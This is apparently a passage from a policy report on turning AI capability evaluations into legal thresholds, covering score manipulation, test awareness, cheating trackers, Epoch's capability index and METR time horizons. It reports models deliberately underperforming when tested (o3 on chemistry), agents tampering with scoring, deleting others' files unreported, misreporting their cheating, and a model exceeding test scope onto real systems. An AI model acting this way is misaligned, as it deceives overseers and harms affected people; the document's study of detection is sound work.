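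These systems have not ended disputes about measurement error. The EU limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the European Commission introduced on-road testing, it let cars emit 2.1 times that amount at first and 1.5 times later, partly to allow for error in portable instruments. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. They won in 2018 because the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the legislature, but lost on appeal in 2022 because they had no standing to sue. An AI law that let an agency set the margin for error could lead to similar lawsuits.

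Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable system for AI auditors. An accreditation programme would offer specialist endorsements, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance for audits. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the two highest are not yet feasible.

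Accreditation certifies that a laboratory can carry out a method properly, so someone has to validate the method first. For dangerous-capability evaluations, validation has barely begun. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working-group report behind SB 53, noted that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. An accreditation scheme that started now could check a laboratory's record-keeping, security and independence, but not whether its scores were right, such as a score for how much a model helps with a pathogen.

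A round robin for AI would be easy to organise in one respect, because every laboratory can hold an identical copy of an open-weight model, and the copies don't degrade. Twice a year, a regulator could send the same model and the same set of new tasks to five or six laboratories, forbid them to confer, and publish the spread of their scores. The regulator would need one of the strongest open-weight models, because a weak model would fail the long tasks on which laboratories are most likely to differ. It could base the legal margin on the measured spread, and accept scores only from laboratories whose results had stayed within it.

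## Can the developer, or the model itself, distort the result?

AI developers usually want high scores because good benchmark results attract customers and investors, and nearly all known manipulation of AI tests has pushed scores up. A legal trigger would instead reward low scores. If a score of 50 percent on a hacking test obliges a developer to delay a release and tighten its security, a score of 49 percent would be more profitable.

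Many companies will face both incentives at once, for skills that overlap. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, so a developer that broadly suppressed its model's hacking ability would probably sell a worse programming assistant. The overlap also gives regulators an easy check, because they should retest any model that leads the market in programming but does poorly at finding flaws. This protection is weaker in biology, where few customers would notice if a general-purpose model did badly on questions about pathogens.

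### How developers raise scores

The simplest way to raise a score is to train the model on the test. Benchmark questions and answers end up on the public internet, where developers collect training data, and the model then reproduces an answer it should have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it often happens by accident. To measure it, the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems in 2024 to match GSM8K, a primary-school mathematics benchmark. Government institutes had used GSM8K in their first joint test. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models at the time barely changed. An agent can also find the answer during the test, for example on the internet. NIST calls this "solution contamination".

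A developer can also submit several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and calculates each model's score from its wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

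This kind of selection raises a score even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the developer keeps the highest. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a developer allowed to discard the lower score would still have ranked above those four models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

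Companies with more models on the leaderboard also collected more of its users' questions, which they could train on. When the researchers raised the share of this material in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor that had entered its own models, and the paper discloses this.

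LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the findings. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, so a company that chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for models the public could not use made no sense. The second point is reasonable for a consumer ranking, but a regulator applying a legal test would need to see every score, including those of versions that never went on sale.

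### How a developer could lower them

The same selection can also lower a score. On the 200-task test from the previous section, with a threshold of 50 percent, a model whose true success rate is 55 percent has about an 8 percent chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. If the developer makes ten equally capable versions and tests each once on different tasks, there is a better than even chance that at least one will score below the threshold, and the developer can release that one. A rule that counts every test of a given model would not stop this, because each version is technically a new model. The law would have to count tests of all the versions from the same training run. Singh and colleagues similarly propose that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

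A developer could also send the tester a weaker version than the one it sells. On Chatbot Arena, nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. Regulators could easily detect a substitution by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files, at the test and again at release. Changing a single weight changes the code. But developers often compress or adjust a model before release for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch should lead to a new test rather than an accusation.

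A developer can use weak elicitation without saying anything false, for example by setting a small token budget and reporting it accurately. The main defence is the attacker-based standard of effort described earlier.

Removing a narrow skill is harder to judge, since it may be exactly what the law is meant to encourage. A developer that leaves dangerous virology out of the training data may have made its model safer. But suppose the official test covers 50 laboratory procedures, and the developer trains the model to fail at those 50 while it can still handle hundreds of similar ones. The score would fall even though the model was almost as dangerous as before. Testers could detect this by adding new tasks on similar procedures. They could also fine-tune a copy of the model on a little relevant material. If the skill comes back at once, the developer had only hidden it.

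A developer can also test checkpoints during training and release the last one that scores below the threshold. Up to a point this is ordinary compliance, like building a lorry just under a weight limit. But the chosen checkpoint's score is probably too low by chance, and better tools may raise it above the threshold soon after release. Re-testing would catch most such cases.

There seems to be no public case of a developer lowering a dangerous-capability score to escape a legal duty. This is weak evidence that developers won't do it, because hardly any law has yet given them a reason to.

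### When the model recognises the test

A model can also distort its own score without any instruction from its developer. It would have to notice that it is being tested and then do worse than it could. Researchers have observed both behaviors.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 records into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, reported an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a document saying that a model that did too well in chemistry would not be deployed. In some runs, o3 then deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly. A legal capability threshold would create much the same situation, and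 models' training data includes information about laws.

These were staged situations, and a model that underperforms in one may never do so in an official test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives little weight to such artificial demonstrations. METR knew of no case outside such demonstrations in which an agent had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power. It did find that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

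### Cheating

Cheating is much better documented than deliberate underperformance. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

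The cheating rates for the 20 models tested range from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates can also differ widely within one company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out within a week of each other. A regulator therefore cannot correct for cheating by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

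Cheating can greatly raise a model's score on a test of dangerous ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so the average would have passed a 35 percent threshold only if cheating counted. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single models.

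Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is a poor way to find out. UK AISI gave five leading models hacking tests, and all of them cheated. When questioned afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats the resulting counts as minimums because that model may have missed some.

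Counting cheating as success makes a model look too capable, while counting it as failure can hide a real ability. METR got two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. An agent that copies a published solution has shown nothing about its hacking skill, but one that breaks into the computer running the test may have shown more skill than the task required. In a legal test, testers should report honest successes, cheating and failures separately. When a model cheats on a task, they should close off the shortcut and repeat the task.

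### Volkswagen

Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected legal emissions tests. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to work out when a car was on a laboratory test bench. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

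Repeating the official test would not have revealed this. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one of the Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit. After they reported their results in May 2014, California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The two agencies then refused to approve the 2016 models, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

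The EPA responded by adding tests that it did not describe to manufacturers in advance. The EU introduced road tests for new models in 2017, and later gave the European Commission power to check cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, besides the cost of buying back cars, and two of its employees went to prison. American law had long banned "defeat devices" and required manufacturers to disclose any software that changed the emissions controls, so prosecutors did not have to argue about whether the conduct was wrong. An AI law could similarly ban any undisclosed training or setting that makes a model less capable under test than in use.

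AI testers would have a harder job than the researchers in West Virginia. Any car emits exhaust when someone drives it, but a model's ordinary work rarely shows whether it could help make a weapon, so there is no obvious equivalent of the road test. For hacking and programming, though, a regulator could compare test scores with what the model achieves inside the company. Investigators could also read Volkswagen's software once they had it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. A model may also have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

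### What each countermeasure would catch

| Countermeasure | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights, or to a version without safeguards | Low scores due to refusals; skills the developer has hidden but not removed | Abilities nobody thinks to test |
| New, unannounced tasks | Contamination; failure trained into the published tasks | A model that recognises tests in general |
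| Matching the tested files to the released ones | A weaker version sent for testing | Better tools added after the test |
| Training records | Training on the test, or training to fail it | Habits that training produced by accident |
| Sworn statements and penalties | Deliberate deception, if it comes to light | Underperformance the developer does not know about |
| Whistleblower protection | Deliberate deception that staff know about | The same |

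Access to the weights has the best evidence behind it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a project that UK AISI took part in, one team secretly trained some of five models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, and questioning the models from outside failed when they imitated a weaker model well. But further training recovered the full performance of the underperforming models, even with only one correct example of the task. It sometimes improved the other models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. A law concerned with ability does not need that proof, because it can use the score after the extra training.

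A law that gives testers access to models without safeguards should also require them to contain those models. UK AISI received Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled and gave it internet access, which was normal in its hacking tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

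Secret tasks are easy to organise. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But secret tasks lose their value once a developer has seen them, so a regulator would have to keep writing new ones. Developers may also object in court to a test they cannot inspect.

Penalties deter cheating only if they are large compared with what the developer gains. If avoiding a delay is worth $100 million and a developer that cheats has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $500 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The European maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, which is enough on these assumptions. California's low maximum is a weakness in a law that, according to Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.), relies on companies to design their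 own risk management and disclose the evidence.

Whistleblowers make it more likely that a developer who distorts a test result will be caught. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepared a weaker version of the model for the testers might not qualify. Extending protection to anyone who works on training or testing, including contractors, would have little downside.

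### What METR could verify at Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. METR's staff called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. A law that also treated limited abilities as evidence of safety would depend on the model not having scored low on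 purpose. METR raised a related concern in 2025, warning that an earlier Anthropic report might be overconfident about its model's behaviour, partly because of how it dealt with the model's awareness of being tested.

Access improved soon afterwards. Since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The arrangement soon produced a sharper result in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

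Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but nobody outside the company could have known how close the figure was to 2 without seeing the private report. Developers would make many such statements under a legal threshold, which is a good reason to require them to publish their estimate and its range whenever they say they are below the threshold.

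Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could at least say that material was missing and describe it in general terms. The evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

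SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that the company can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Even so, in May 2026 METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, which is evidence that METR's judgment remains independent. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic grants that access voluntarily and only a law could make it a right.

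Even with that right, an auditor could not promise to detect every deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only the highest, which is not yet feasible, would rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend that auditors interview staff and have access to the inside of the model, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power. When a published report must omit confidential material, they would let the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator see the full version. If a legal duty depends on the result, the regulator should always get the full version.

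## Could a composite capability index be the legal number?

When a legal duty depends on one test, a developer knows exactly which skill to suppress. A composite index combines many tests into one number, so a developer that wanted a lower score would have to make its model worse at much of what customers pay for. The best-known example is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 points on its release on 9 November 2026. A statute could specify a value on this scale, just as it now specifies 10²⁶ operations.

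### How Epoch builds the index

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability around that point.

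Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by each slope gives about 0.37 and 0.97, which the formula converts to expected scores of 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

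| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply, the benchmark is better at separating models of similar ability, but only for a short time. By the same formula, a model with an index score of 174 should get about 91 percent on WeirdML and over 99 percent on ARC-AGI.

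Software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the published scores, so nobody at Epoch sets the difficulties by hand. It rates a benchmark as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. The scores of two models can therefore be compared even if the models never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

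The raw scale is arbitrary, so Epoch rescales it to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch gives every other model an average estimate and a 90 percent credible interval, the range that contains its true position with 90 percent probability if the statistical model is right. OpenAI's o3, for example, has an ECI of 147.1 and an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their values.

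Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. Scores outside that range contain little information, since very different models can all score near zero or full marks.

### What a legislature would gain

An index like this can outlast any one of its tests, because Epoch can add a harder benchmark when models reach full marks on an old one and keep the same scale. The formula and code are public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so a developer's expert could repeat the calculation. Scoring can also be quick. Epoch had a score for Fable 5.2 within two days of the model's release.

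Unlike a compute threshold, the index would also help with distilled and efficient models, which are the largest gap in the present laws. A small model that matches a large one on the benchmarks gets a similar ECI, however little computation went into training it.

Developers often publish only their best results. Epoch reduces this bias by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, and it reports all of these results, whether high or low. This guards against inflated scores, but a legal threshold would give developers a reason to want low ones, so a regulator would have to run most of the tests itself.

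### Scores that move after the fact

The software fits all the scores together, so new results for one model can change another model's score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed, and that Epoch may revisit the two anchors.

The reported score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already changed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts it at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Bogaart and colleagues later put it at 169, and neither account explains the difference. In November, Epoch replaced its statistical method with a Bayesian one, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as a better way to estimate uncertainty. But the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. New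 benchmark results for Astra probably account for some of the remaining difference. Bogaart and colleagues now give Astra a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which would be surprising if the gap were still only 2 points.

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the three-point revision equals about eleven weeks of progress. If the legal threshold were 168, OpenAI could have sold Astra without further duties under the first figure but not under the second, even though it might not have changed the model.

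Older scores have moved by similar amounts. In an earlier Epoch table, o3 scored 144.3 on its high reasoning setting, below its entire credible interval in the later table. Part of the change may be because the earlier table scored each setting separately, while the later one gives a single figure per model. The credible interval covers uncertainty within one version of the method, not the chance that Epoch will change the method.

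The anchors cause a further problem for models far above them. If x is a model's raw capability, S is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and G is GPT-5's, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (x − S) / (G − S)

Suppose new data widen the estimated gap between the two anchors by 5 percent, while x and S stay the same. A score of 140 falls to 139.5, a score of 170 to 168.1, and a score of 205 to 201.4. The further a model's score is from the anchors, the more it depends on those two old models, which few people will still be testing.

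Small technical choices can also affect the index. Epoch's software cannot process a score of exactly 100 percent, so it substitutes 99.9. Tim H (2026) objects to how much depends on this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the index's formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, an expected score of 99.9 percent would put a model 86 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent would put it only 57 points above. The fit also uses the model's other scores, so the real effect would be smaller, but a developer near a legal threshold would still have reason to dispute the substitution.

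A statute could deal with most of this by freezing one version of the code, the benchmark list and the estimated difficulties. A new model's score would then depend only on its own results. But the frozen benchmarks would eventually become too easy, and the law would lose the main advantage of a composite. Alternatively, the statute could make the score on the day of the decision final and apply later revisions only to later models. This would give developers certainty, but two equally capable models might be treated differently if the index was revised between their decisions.

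### Missing scores, ownership and private versions

The four-score rule would leave some models without a number. A developer's unreleased model has no score until someone runs the tests, so the law would have to require testing. A very strong model might also fail to qualify because it scored above 90 percent on nearly every test. And a model that works only with DNA sequences cannot be tested on mathematics or programming, although Executive Order 14110 set a much lower compute threshold for such models than for others.

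Epoch has full rights over the index and can change it whenever it likes. That suits a research group, but companies with legal duties would need notice of changes and a chance to object. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, by Ho and colleagues, and some DeepMind safety researchers worked on it. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but a competitor facing a penalty would raise DeepMind's involvement. An agency could avoid both problems by running its own copy of the public code with its own test results.

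Companies can also run their own versions of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added its own benchmarks. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The company's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because too few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same notes, records that Anthropic used this version in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. A law that referred only to "an ECI score" could therefore produce two different numbers for the same model, and outsiders could not check the private one.

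### Does general capability track danger?

The case for a single number depends on how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects, although one passage of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures. The ECI's correlations with individual benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, but the index includes those benchmarks, so some agreement is automatic.

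These figures probably overstate how well the index separates current models. Many of the benchmarks cover models from several years, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 one at almost any task. Regulators mostly have to compare models released within a few months of each other, and benchmarks are more likely to rank those models differently.

Epoch has found a second pattern in benchmark scores beyond general capability, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. Its separate scores for mathematics and software engineering also show differences between models that a general score misses. Epoch calculates these scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimating a model's capability from one subject's benchmarks alone. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, then a record, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167, even though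 Astra was ahead on the general index. The software engineering scores would be more relevant to a law about AI that writes attack software, and the general index would rank the two models in the wrong order for that purpose.

Hacking is an even clearer case because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate Cyber ECI. An earlier version used about fifteen, mostly tests of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and showed Claude Mythos Preview as a major advance in that skill. Some models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general one.

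The Cyber ECI measures something much closer to what legislators fear, but it has limits as a legal number. Epoch scales every subject so that the same two anchor models are 20 points apart, so nobody can use the scores to tell whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability. The cyber score also comes from a separate calculation that may lag behind updates to the general index.

A model can be dangerous well before it leads any index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI and scores where the closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch's researchers gave it Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. In an offline test, without human help, the model worked out how to attack six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.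 It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. A general threshold set near the frontier would miss GLM 5.3.

Developers also get no credit under a general index for making a model safer. If a company left dangerous virology out of its training data, the model's mathematics and programming scores would hardly change, and neither would its ECI. The company would have the same duties as a competitor that had left the material in. A specialised model can also have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, as Epoch acknowledges.

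A high ECI does not guarantee good results, even on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models, which top the ECI, and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but a hacker or a biologist would also use a model for particular tasks, and a regulator could not tell from the index alone how well the model would do them.

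### A weighted average instead

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach with its Intelligence Index, which combines weighted scores from nine evaluations without estimating a hidden capability. According to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the evaluations cover office work, customer service in banking, command-line tasks, scientific programming, physics research, difficult exam questions, factual knowledge and reading long documents. Running all nine on GPT-6 Astra cost about $3,000.

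| Model | General ECI, as Lee reports it | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 61 |

The two indices differ on which model is best. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Fable 5.1, while Epoch is 99 percent confident that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. Each index can be accurate for its own tests. Epoch calculates its 99 percent confidence with its choice of benchmarks and its formula held fixed, so the figure should not reassure a judge who has to decide whether those were the right benchmarks.

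A weighted average suits a statute better in one respect, because a rival's new model cannot change an old model's score. The weights are also visible, so anyone can check the total. If the nine tests counted equally, for example, a gain of 9 points on one would raise the total by 1 point. But the tester has to replace tests as they become too easy, which makes scores from different versions of the index hard to compare, and the index is already at version 4.1.1.

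A legislature could commission its own average of tests for hacking, biology and other dangers, but a low score on one test would still offset a high score on another. A model that scored 90 percent on hacking and 10 percent on biology would average 50, the same as a model that scored 50 on each, yet only the first might be able to break into a well-defended network. The law could avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each danger and imposing a duty as soon as a model crosses any one of them.

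### Safety spending at 205 points

A November 2026 proposal would tie spending on AI safety to an ECI of 205. A rough measure may be good enough for such a duty, since an error of a few points would shift when the spending starts by only a few months. Setting the threshold far above the scores of today's models also gives companies and governments time to plan.

It is uncertain how long the best models will take to reach 205. Fable 5.2 is 31 points below it. At 14 points a year, the best models would get there in about 2.2 years, around the start of 2029. Fable 5.2 was above that trend, and at twice the pace they would get there at the end of 2027. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI reports for models without extended reasoning, they would get there in 2032. The pace has already changed once in the index's history, when reasoning models arrived, so a schedule based on the current rate could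 be off by years.

It is also hard to say what a model at 205 could do. Epoch calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", and nothing in its formula sets 205 apart from other values. The same objection applies to 10²⁶ operations. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, a model at 205, 31 points above Fable 5.2, could complete tasks about 70 times as long, but this is a guess that extrapolates far beyond the data behind the original comparison.

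Measuring such a model would require benchmarks much harder than those in Epoch's example, because a model at 205 should score over 99 percent on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. For the model to score below 90 percent, a benchmark with WeirdML's slope would need a difficulty of at least 177.5, and one with ARC-AGI's slope would need a difficulty of about 194.5. Epoch's inclusion rule requires four such scores, so whoever chose those benchmarks over the next two years would largely decide when the duty began.

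The threshold would also come late for some of the dangers the money is meant to address. GLM 5.3 could already attack Firefox in November 2026, and safety research takes years to produce results. Increasing the budget gradually with each year's best score would make more sense than waiting for a score of 205.

Comparing models is a sounder use of the index. A law could cover any model that is at least 90 percent likely to be more capable than a named reference model. On Epoch's November figures, the law would cover GPT-6 Astra if the reference were Fable 5.1, but not if it were Claude Opus 5.5, because Astra is only 72 percent likely to be more capable than that model. Stretching the scale between the anchors would not change the result, because the models would stay in the same order, but new benchmark results could.

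The European Commission could use an index to find capable models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, since its test for high-impact capabilities already compares models with one another. It could then test those models on hacking, biology and the other abilities that a general score leaves out.

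## Could the length of task a model can finish be the legal number?

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human expert's hours, that a model should complete half the time. A statute could say that a duty begins at eight hours, and most voters would feel they understood it, because most people have some idea of how much a professional gets done in that time. A score of 170 on Epoch's index means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale.

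On this measure, unlike on the index, a competitor's new release cannot change an older model's score, because METR fits each model's result separately.

### From timed experts to one number

METR starts by timing people on each task. It describes them as skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needed 2 hours and another 8, the length would be 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

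The model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Software fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task of length t,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 50%, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To get a 95% confidence interval, it repeatedly draws a random sample of the families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve.

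Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which roughly matches METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

| Length of task | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 46% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which comes to about 71 minutes for this model. The term "time horizon" alone in a statute could therefore mean 12 hours or 71 minutes.

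The curve is also very shallow. If the model succeeded on 50 percent of eight-hour tasks instead of 56 percent, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be 8 hours instead of 12. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so that difference is about two tasks. The shorter tasks also affect the fit, but a few results on long tasks can move the horizon by hours.

Success rates far from 50 percent are even harder to use. An attacker who can retry might care about tasks that a model completes only one time in five. The formula gives a length of about 121 hours for that success rate, but no task in the suite at the time was longer than 30 hours, so the figure would be an extrapolation. At the other extreme, one of the original study's main authors estimates in a note for METR that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths.

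### What the hours mean

The hours in a time horizon are how long a human expert would take to do a task, which indicates how difficult it is. An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for eight hours, as people often assume. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

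The experts also start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the code could do.

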